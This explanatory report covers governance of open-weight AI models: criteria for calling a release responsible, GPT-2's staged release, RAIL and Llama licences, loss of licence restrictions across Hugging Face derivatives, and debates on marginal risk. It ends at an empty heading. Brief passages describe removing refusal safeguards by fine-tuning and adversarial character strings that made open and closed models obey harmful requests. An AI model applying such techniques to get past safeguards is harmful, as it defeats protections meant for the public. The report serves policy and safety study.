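# Open-source AI models classed as responsible: the criteria, and how they could enter international rules

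## What an open-weight model is and what calling one responsible would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and change such a model. In 2025 more than half of commercially available foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications) were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

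Published models reach researchers, hospitals and small companies, but also criminals. Governments, standards bodies, developers and researchers have therefore looked for ways to classify some releases as responsible and attach consequences to that status, such as lighter legal duties. No international body appears to grant such a status. The closest equivalents are the G7's labels for how open a model is and the "digital public good" designation, but neither means that a release was found to be safe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of developers' safety practices, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Later that year, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still found no risk thresholds written specifically for open-weight models.

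Work at the United Nations is at an early stage. The scientific panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025 suggested in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that UN bodies could help coordinate global standards for open models. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models among malicious groups. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, governments reaffirmed a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Classing a model as responsible would take more than a broad commitment like this, because it requires criteria that a particular model can meet or fail.

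### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

A language model is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are numbers that start out random, so an untrained model's output is noise. Training feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. The trained weights are stored in a large file. The software that runs them is short by comparison and much the same from one model to the next, so whoever has the file has, for practical purposes, the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds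 of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights slightly and its behaviour with them. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. The changed copy is called a derivative, and its maker can publish it in turn. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. Tse and colleagues point to experiments in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and to others in which harmless, commonly used data weakened the refusals by accident.

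A licence is the legal text accompanying a model's files that sets out what the recipient may do with them. Permissive licences allow almost anything, while restrictive ones forbid certain users or uses, or attach other conditions. These limits are legal rather than technical, so the model still works for someone who ignores them. People who upload derivatives of a model to sharing platforms also do not reliably carry over the original's use restrictions.

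A developer can publish some or all of a model's weights, training code, training data, test results and documentation. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, paid programming access and downloadable weights, to weights, data and code released together without restrictions on use. Most of what the public calls "open source" AI is at the downloadable-weights step. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and come with the code for running them but not for training them.

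### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and users send in requests. The provider can log the requests, filter both requests and answers, limit how much each user may ask, close accounts, and add a hidden mark that identifies the output as machine-made. If someone finds a flaw, the provider can fix it for every customer at once or take the model offline.

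Once a user has downloaded a model, their requests no longer pass through the developer's systems, so the developer cannot see what they do with the model or cut them off. Filters included with the download are separate programs that the user can leave out. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and every product built on the old weights keeps the flaw.

The developer also cannot take the release back. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A company that keeps its weights private, by contrast, can still publish them later. Because release is irreversible, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what developers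 do beforehand.

The contrast between open-weight and hosted models is less sharp in practice. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and customers have used such services to override safeguards. Providers also see little of what customers do with the answers. Meanwhile, the largest open-weight models require expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps most amateurs from modifying them. That barrier gives less protection than it seems to, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

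Publishing a model's weights divides control over it among several parties. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes the division. The developer decides on training, testing, documentation and release. The repository decides what to display about the model's origin and which access limits to enforce. Whoever builds a product on the model decides which data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. If this is right, a designation for developers can fairly cover only their own decisions, and a model that holds it can still end up in a badly built product.

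### Openness, responsibility and exemption

Policy arguments about open models often run together an openness label, a finding that a release was responsible, and a legal exemption.

An openness label shows which parts of a model are public and under what licence. The best known comes from the Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, which released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the definition requires that people be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Labels of this kind exist partly to stop "openwashing", which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes as marketing a model as open source when its licence is restrictive. The definition doesn't consider what the model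 can do, so a hospital can tell from the label that it may adapt the model, but not whether the model gives dangerous advice.

To call a release responsible is to judge the decision to publish it. That judgement depends on facts that no licence contains: what the model can do in dangerous fields, how it behaves once someone has removed its safeguards, what comparable tools people already had, and what the developer knew at the time. It can also conflict with an openness label. Responsible AI Licenses, which *MusGO* (2025) presents as a more nuanced form of openness, forbid certain uses. If a developer adopts one out of caution, the release fails the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires freedom of use for any purpose. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The UN panel describes BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research consortium produced in 2022, as open source, while Bengio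 and colleagues place it one step short of fully open because its licence restricts use.

A legal exemption places fewer duties on open models than on closed ones. The European Union's AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some of its duties. In the United States, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration planned to leave such models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI. There can be sound reasons for exemptions, such as sparing researchers and small developers paperwork. But a model can qualify through its licence or price without passing a safety test, and the American exemption would remove an opportunity to test it. Whether open models should have lighter duties at all is disputed, since their weights cannot be recalled after release, which is also an argument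 for stricter testing.

### The six parts of a designation

Whatever its name, a designation has to settle six things:

1. what it judges: a model, a particular release of that model, or the developer;
2. the criteria;
3. who assesses;
4. on what evidence;
5. what the holder gains;
6. how the status ends.

A responsible status could apply to a model, its release or its developer, and the choice affects what is rewarded. A developer can release the same weights carefully or carelessly. In August 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models and co-developer of the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. A status for the release would give credit for that sequence, which a status for the model would ignore. A status for the developer would reward good procedures, but it would also carry over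 to the company's next model, which may be far more capable. If the status applies to the model, assessors also have to decide how to treat modified versions. Tse and colleagues would have them look beyond the model as shipped to the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it.

Criteria can concern conduct (did the developer run these tests and publish the results?) or outcomes (is the risk below a certain level?). Conduct is easier to check, but the public cares about outcomes, which have to be measured against a baseline. Many proposals use marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues would also consider how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance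 through its cyber defences or through checks by companies that make DNA to order. The same model could then be acceptable in one country and not in another, which complicates an international status because released weights are available everywhere at once. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, from August 2026, still lists the place of guardrails, and who gets a say in setting them, as open questions.

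The assessor might be the developer, a private auditor or a public institute. The essay on dri.es favours the system used for cars, in which governments set safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Self-certification is quick, but it leaves the verdict to the developer, who has the most to gain from it. Independent assessors are scarce. The UN panel warns that the skills needed to evaluate the most capable models are missing in most countries, even in many rich ones. Open weights make independent assessment easier, because any competent laboratory can download a Chinese or American model and examine it without the developer's cooperation, though only after the model has been released.

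Open-weight models are harder to assess than hosted ones. Prompting the finished model shows how it behaves with its safeguards in place, which gives only a lower bound on what it could do if someone removed them. Assessors also have to attack the model as someone trying to misuse it would, by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, and they need full access before publication to do this.

The reward for being classed as responsible can be as small as the right to use a name, or it can be money. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit in advance to paying American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues for a safe harbour, a legal provision that shields those who meet its conditions from certain liabilities. The more a status is worth, the harder developers will work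 to satisfy its wording, and the more the quality of the evidence matters.

Open-weight models differ most from other certified products in what happens when the status is withdrawn. A regulator who withdraws approval from a hosted service can have the provider switch it off. If assessors decide after publication that an open-weight model is too dangerous, they can withdraw the designation, platforms can stop offering the files, and cautious companies can stop building on them, but existing copies will still work. A scheme also needs a rule for whether a fine-tuned copy inherits the original's status, loses it, or needs its own assessment. The law offers little guidance because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it is unclear who should answer for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model and misuses it.

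## Staged release and licences that forbid harmful uses, 2019 to 2023

### GPT-2's release in four steps

In early 2019 the American AI laboratory OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, with the new ability to write coherent paragraphs, and was unsure whether publishing it was wise. OpenAI (2024) later recalled in a comment to a US government agency that it had worried people might use GPT-2 for malicious purposes such as writing phishing emails. In February it published only a small version with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between versions gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

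OpenAI watched for misuse of the versions it had already released, and gave four research institutions access to the unreleased full model. According to OpenAI's August 2019 account, Cornell University studied whether the model's text could deceive readers, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise the model's output after fine-tuning.

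In Cornell's study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

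OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and said readers found the full model's output only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). Publishing the weights would also help researchers learn to detect the model's output. Withholding them had become less useful because more than five groups that OpenAI had spoken with had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models.

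This was an early argument from marginal risk, and its strength depends heavily on the baseline. The full model looks like a larger step when compared with the 355-million-parameter version, which had scored 6.07. OpenAI had also not set a threshold beforehand for stopping the release. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plans, but the propaganda experiment did not change them.

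Opinion outside OpenAI was divided. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of its own model, Grover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

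Staged release had a mixed record after GPT-2. OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's much stronger successor of 2020, only as a hosted service, saying that it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful. Its next open-weight language models came out in August 2025 and, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried a staged release in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Staged release also lets the developer choose who examines its model, and those examiners may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who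 gets early access. Staged access returned in the release frameworks of 2026.

### How a licence forbids harmful uses

Staged release ends once the weights are published. To influence how people use a model after that, a group of researchers turned to licences. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers could complement legislation by writing forbidden uses into the licence terms, making responsible use "legally enforceable". The RAIL Initiative, which started in 2019, promotes these Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Its *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL licence as one that forbids certain applications and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions. An "Open" RAIL licence also makes the material free of charge and lets recipients relicense it on any terms that keep the restrictions.

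The initiative helped to write such a licence for the language model BLOOM in May 2022, and other developers, including Stability AI, soon adapted it. BigScience (2022), the consortium that built BLOOM, listed 13 forbidden uses in an attachment to the licence. Some are abuses that few people would defend, such as exploiting minors or spreading false information to harm others, but the list also covers ordinary professional work, such as using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

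Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include these restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with the recipient, and must provide a copy of the licence. Derivatives include fine-tuned copies and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. In *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode, a project that publishes models for writing software, gives the example of a company that turns a BigCode model into a commercial coding assistant and must include the restrictions in its customers' terms.

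Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence, which works in much the same way. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* incorporates a separate use policy that forbids, among other things, creating malware, developing weapons, military applications and operating critical infrastructure. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must supply a copy of the agreement. Two other terms protect Meta's business. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out need separate permission, which Meta may refuse, and nobody may use the model or its output to improve a competing language model. The licence for the later Llama 3.2 kept both the use policy and the 700 million threshold.

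The two licences treat breaches differently. Meta may terminate the agreement if the user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". BLOOM's licence has no such clause for misuse. It grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence and provides for termination only when users sue over patents, though BigScience reserves a right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". Because the copyright grant is subject to the licence's conditions, one could argue that a forbidden use was never permitted, but that is less direct than an order to delete the files.

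### The conflict with the Open Source Definition

Meta presented Llama 2 as open source. Fortune (2023) contrasted the 700 million clause with Mark Zuckerberg's announcement, which praised open source for letting many more developers build with new technology. The Open Source Initiative objected to this label on the basis of its Open Source Definition, the standard for software licences that predates its definition for AI. Point 5 of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 rules out restrictions on using a program in a specific field. Even for export controls, a licence may remind users that the controls exist but may not itself require users to comply with them.

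Llama 2 fails on both points because its user threshold excludes a group of companies and its use policy excludes fields of work. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* defends the rule mainly on the grounds that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, aircraft and rockets because its licence left those uses open. The initiative argued that Meta's policy prohibits work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure that could benefit society. Even a requirement to obey the law is a problem, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

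BLOOM's licence has no user threshold, but its list of forbidden uses conflicts with point 6. The list opens with a requirement to obey every applicable law. BigScience opened a thread for comments, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where a researcher in linguistic steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking text) soon objected to the ban on distributing machine-written text without a disclaimer. A disclaimer could defeat the purpose of such research.

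RAIL's drafters do not dispute the classification, and BigCode states that its licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The drafters use "open" to mean that anyone can get the model without paying, adapt it and redistribute it, including commercially. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at the hosting platform Hugging Face who helped write the licence, told Analytics India Magazine that an open-source licence had not been possible for BLOOM because of the potential uses of such a model. BigCode says that a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it while still releasing it openly.

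The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* advises people whose harmless work falls under a ban to contact the licensor, who can grant an exception. This is sensible for a company with a legal department, but it gives up the freedom to use a technology without asking anyone, which the Open Source Initiative wants to protect. It is also harder to see how this works for BLOOM, whose licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a research collaboration.

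People still disagree about whether the definition itself should change. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, a guest article published by the Open Source Initiative, suggested that the more important question was whether to embrace responsible licensing as "a flavor of open". It also cited John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who considered use restrictions ineffective. The answer affects both money and legal duties. A contributor to *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a discussion on the initiative's forum, pointed out that the European Union might face pressure to extend its exemption for open-source models to restricted ones. The same licences later became an issue for the G7's openness labels and the digital public good designation.

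The name "Responsible AI Licence" (RAIL) is misleading as a basis for classing models as responsible, because a developer can attach the licence to a model without having tested it. "Responsible" refers to users' promise to avoid the forbidden uses, so the licence's value depends on whether users receive the terms and whether anyone can enforce them.

### How far the restrictions travel

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined whether such constraints carry over to models derived from the original. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags, documentation and repository names to identify 1,033,781 links between models and their descendants. Some descendants were fine-tuned copies, some were compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and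 some were merges, which blend the weights of several models.

A program then searched the licence texts for ethical restrictions, roughly by looking for prohibitions near words for harms such as surveillance or malware. The researchers checked it against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% were restrictive, and it found 91% of all the restrictive ones. The researchers found 1,916 models with such restrictions at the root of a family tree, and these had 133,812 descendants within ten steps of derivation.

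The share of descendants with visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35% would still show the restrictions after two steps and about 12% after four. The share fell at different speeds in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but it fell a great deal in all three.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from the public record if any restriction applies. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the source. The share then moved up and down, exceeding half at some points between the second and fourth steps, before falling to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the point where it drops to 20% or less the "governance horizon" and put it at seven steps. That figure can be misleading, because most models already fail the test at the first step. With a cut-off of 40%, the horizon would be one step.

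Licence restrictions are mostly lost because people upload a derivative and leave the licence field empty, or build on a model whose own record is incomplete. Openly replacing a restrictive licence with a permissive one seems to be much rarer, at least among the merges that Xu and colleagues measured. When a merge combined restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% of the resulting models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with readable licences were restricted.

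The researchers looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software, to see whether all open ecosystems lose track of their licences like this. They followed packages that depend on code under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to keep its terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of licences fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They attribute this to software packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable files, whereas changing a model's weights leaves no such record unless someone writes it. The comparison is loose because the PyPI measure tracks how strict licences are, while the measure for models tracks whether restrictions are visible at all.

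They also simulated remedies. If the platform automatically copied restrictions from a model's ancestors, the horizon would stay at seven steps even if the rule reached half of the models with missing licences, because many family trees contain no ancestor with a clear licence to copy. Requiring every such model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps at half coverage and 19.8 at three quarters. Part of that gain comes from the default, which would restrict models whose makers may never have intended any restriction.

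These figures cover only licence documentation on one platform at one moment. Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction can remain legally binding after its notice has disappeared, and that a visible notice may be unenforceable. A missing notice also does not mean that anyone has misused the model. But a developer cannot expect people to honour terms they have never seen, and a "responsible" status recorded in the same voluntary fields would probably disappear from derivatives just as fast.

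The losses continue when models go into products. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from Hugging Face into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Licences written for machine learning, the family that includes use restrictions, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, which is less impressive because they impose few conditions.

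### Enforcement

Even where the notice survives, someone has to enforce the restrictions. The RAIL Initiative leaves this to the licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when they are not actively enforced, because they always could be. This is plausible for an established company with a reputation and assets to lose, but much less so for a fraudster who runs the model on a private computer.

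Developers have few technical means of enforcing these licences. BigScience's licence provides for restricting misuse remotely, but BigCode, which uses a closely related licence, concedes that its models have no built-in mechanism for this, so it can work only for hosted copies. Meta asks people to report violations of its Llama 2 policy by email, so it depends on someone noticing the misuse and recognising the model involved. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) focuses on this lack of technical means. Differences between the licences' clauses also make enforcement harder. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which analysed licences in more than 170,000 model repositories, called for standard wording to avoid confusing users and making the licences less effective.

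OpenAI's 2024 comment gives an example of enforcement on a hosted model. With Microsoft, the company had detected state-backed hackers using its models to assist in cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. It argued that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but RAIL's authors accept much of it. They warn licensors that for some misuses "the mere presence of the restrictions" may not be enough. *Don't Trust the Label* advises developers who need compliance to add contracts or gated access, where people must identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. Meta had already gated Llama 2 this way on Hugging Face. Gating lets a developer identify the people who download a model directly, but not those who later receive copies from them.

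## The dispute over releasing powerful models, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA language model only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights quickly leaked. Two US senators then wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the release strategy (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Meta still published Llama 2 that July, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only as hosted services. Policymakers, as well as companies, were now considering which approach was responsible. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and in October President Biden ordered a government report on open weights.

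### The case for controlled release

In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They were concerned about models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks and could cause extreme harm, meaning significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. Such a model might help an untrained person obtain a biological weapon or help attackers disable critical infrastructure. They did not claim that any existing model was too risky to publish.

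The argument relied partly on a forecast. Anthropic tested its own model with biosecurity experts and reported in 2023 that the added danger was probably small but could become real within two to three years. That period has passed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that anyone has received such help, but the concern now extends to models already released.

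Both camps accepted that a release is irreversible, but they disagreed about whether it helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software, publishing the code often favours defenders, because attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, a patch usually repairs a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Seger and colleagues, building on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, expected these advantages to weaken with AI models. Developers often can't tell what inside a model causes a dangerous behaviour, and their fixes tend to be partial.

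Users also have less reason to install the fixes. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model may remove something that person wants, such as an image generator's ability to produce nude art. Cost does little to stop people from running a released model. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour.

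The conclusion that openness would favour attackers was presented as tentative, and later evidence has not settled the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain, although it cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

### Sharing a model without publishing its weights

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could get much of the benefit of openness by other means, and they listed alternatives for each of three common reasons for publishing a model.

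| Reason for publishing | Alternatives | Weaknesses they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Access for vetted auditors; professional "red teams" that attack the model to find flaws; staged release; rewards for reporting safety failures | Developers may choose friendly auditors, and testers without full access may miss problems |
| Faster progress, including in safety research | Plug-ins that connect the model to other services; weights for vetted partners; research interfaces that allow fine-tuning; prizes for safety breakthroughs; a fixed share of profits or staff time for safety | Partners may leak the weights, and the access a developer grants can determine what researchers study |
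| Wider control over AI | Public consultations and citizens' assemblies; democratically chosen oversight boards; regulation | Industry may gain too much influence over the regulators |

Some of these substitutes are weaker than they look. An early OpenAI scheme offered $20,000 in prizes for feedback on ChatGPT and drew more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that the company's own testers had not already noticed. Research into a model's internal workings needs full or nearly full access to the weights. Seger and colleagues replied that in 2023 the techniques were too immature to use on the largest models, an objection that would hold only until the techniques improved.

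The alternatives for widening control also provide a different benefit than releasing the weights does. A citizens' assembly might influence what a company's model refuses to do, but it doesn't let a hospital run the model on its own computers. The privacy a hospital gains by doing so is not among the three reasons they examined, and it is one of the hardest benefits to reproduce without releasing the weights.

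Beyond access, Seger and colleagues recommended that developers let testers fine-tune a model before release, to see how others could modify it for misuse. They also wanted standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when it is safe to release each component, such as weights or training code, since different combinations let people do different things. That recommendation comes close to asking for the criteria that a "responsible" designation would need. Where the stakes are high, they wanted governments to enforce safety measures, for instance through liability, licensing or fines. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

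The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several of these ideas, including full access for auditors before release and staged release, among the measures open to developers of open-weight models. But keeping weights private delays public access less than it once seemed to. The report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so if another developer publishes a comparable model, one company's decision to withhold its weights may delay public access to a capability by only months.

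### The case for openness

Many of the arguments for publishing weights came up at a workshop that Princeton and Stanford held in 2023. Klyman reports in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* that Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, pointed to PyTorch, a widely shared set of tools for building AI. She argued that opening a technology to a larger community speeds up progress, and that outside scrutiny makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face went further, arguing that responsible development requires openness because nothing else gives outsiders meaningful transparency and recourse.

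Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, argued that not every developer has to be fully transparent, but some must be, because researchers cannot otherwise answer important policy questions. William Isaac of Google DeepMind responded to the general enthusiasm by saying that releasing highly capable systems is "not costless".

Research access is probably the best-supported of these arguments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, which stops other scientists from repeating experiments on them, while downloaded models remain available. Hosted models' filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive. However, to learn whether a model has amplified biases in its training data, researchers need that data as well as the weights.

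One experiment has supported arguments on both sides of the dispute. Researchers including Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Seger and colleagues argued that this showed that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. Kolter concluded at the workshop that closed models were not guaranteed to be more secure, and that all such models should remain tools under human supervision. Both readings are fair, because the open weights helped researchers create the attack and also let outsiders discover that the closed models were vulnerable.

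The argument that open models increase competition has less evidence behind it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes a Stanford policy brief that credited open models with increasing competition, speeding up innovation and distributing power. Small companies can build on a published model without paying to train their own. But Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the brief, conceded that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented and that openness would do little about the concentrated market for chips. Seger and colleagues noted that the benefit to competition is also limited because the original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements into its products and recruit from the community that made them.

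Local control lets a bank or hospital use a model without sending confidential data to its developer. It also lets people other than the developer decide what the model may say. The developer of a closed model makes that decision for all its users, and Kapoor and colleagues saw danger in leaving it to a few companies as AI increasingly affects how people get information. The same control lets someone remove the safeguards, so the benefit is hard to separate from the risk.

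Defenders can use open models too. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of Security-BERT, a fine-tuned open model that detects cyber threats while keeping data private. Security teams can also imitate attackers more accurately if they have the same tools. NTIA added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, so publication is not the only way defenders benefit.

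The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the benefits of open release for research, adaptation and privacy, but cautions that wider scrutiny makes finding flaws more likely without guaranteeing it. It concludes that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Seger and colleagues would probably not object, since they thought open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits up to 2023. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence of danger should be enough to withhold one of the most capable models.

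### Measuring marginal risk

At the 2023 workshop, Daniel Ho of Stanford asked whether the marginal risk of open models justified special rules for them. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned that question into a six-step method based on threat analysis in computer security. They applied it to earlier studies of misuse, including a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on spear phishing, in which scammers send emails tailored to each victim.

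1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly: scammers with little skill would plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** How much harm would occur without open models? Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much damage spear phishing already causes.
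3. **Examine existing defences.** Email services and operating systems already try to block phishing, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Hazell said little about how well they succeed.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Here the analyst would have to show that open models let more scams through than existing tools do. Hazell did not analyse how they could get around the built-in protections.
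5. **Consider new defences.** Society may adapt, possibly with AI of its own. Hazell discussed AI-based protection but not whether existing protection was inadequate.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The case for serious added harm assumes, for example, that existing filters will fail. Hazell left such assumptions unexamined.

Hazell's paper therefore shows that a model can write the emails, but not whether publishing its weights leads to more successful fraud. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often scams succeed with an open model, with a hosted one and with neither, under real email filters, and then estimate how many more people would attempt them.

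Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies they examined. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, for example, described malware only in broad terms and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily flawed.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but now anyone could use an open image model that someone else had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. There were real victims. Stopping the spread of these models was no longer feasible because they could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the fine-tuned models and the distribution of the images.

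They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws because tools for this already existed, and both ChatGPT and Llama 2 could spot the flaw in a sample of vulnerable code. But this finding assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it should not be applied to newer models without fresh testing. By 2026, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, AI agents could find previously unknown software flaws. This ability helps whoever uses it first.

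The paper that proposed the method acknowledges other limits. The method does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release one. It also cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of.

A deeper problem is who has to prove what. Seger and colleagues worried about models that did not exist yet, so no record of incidents could have confirmed their concern. If critics must first show real harm, the evidence may arrive after the weights are public, but developers who must first show that a model adds no danger may never be able to publish anything powerful. Kapoor and colleagues clarified which evidence was missing but could not say who should bear the risk in the meantime. More than two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how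 much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

### How small risks add up

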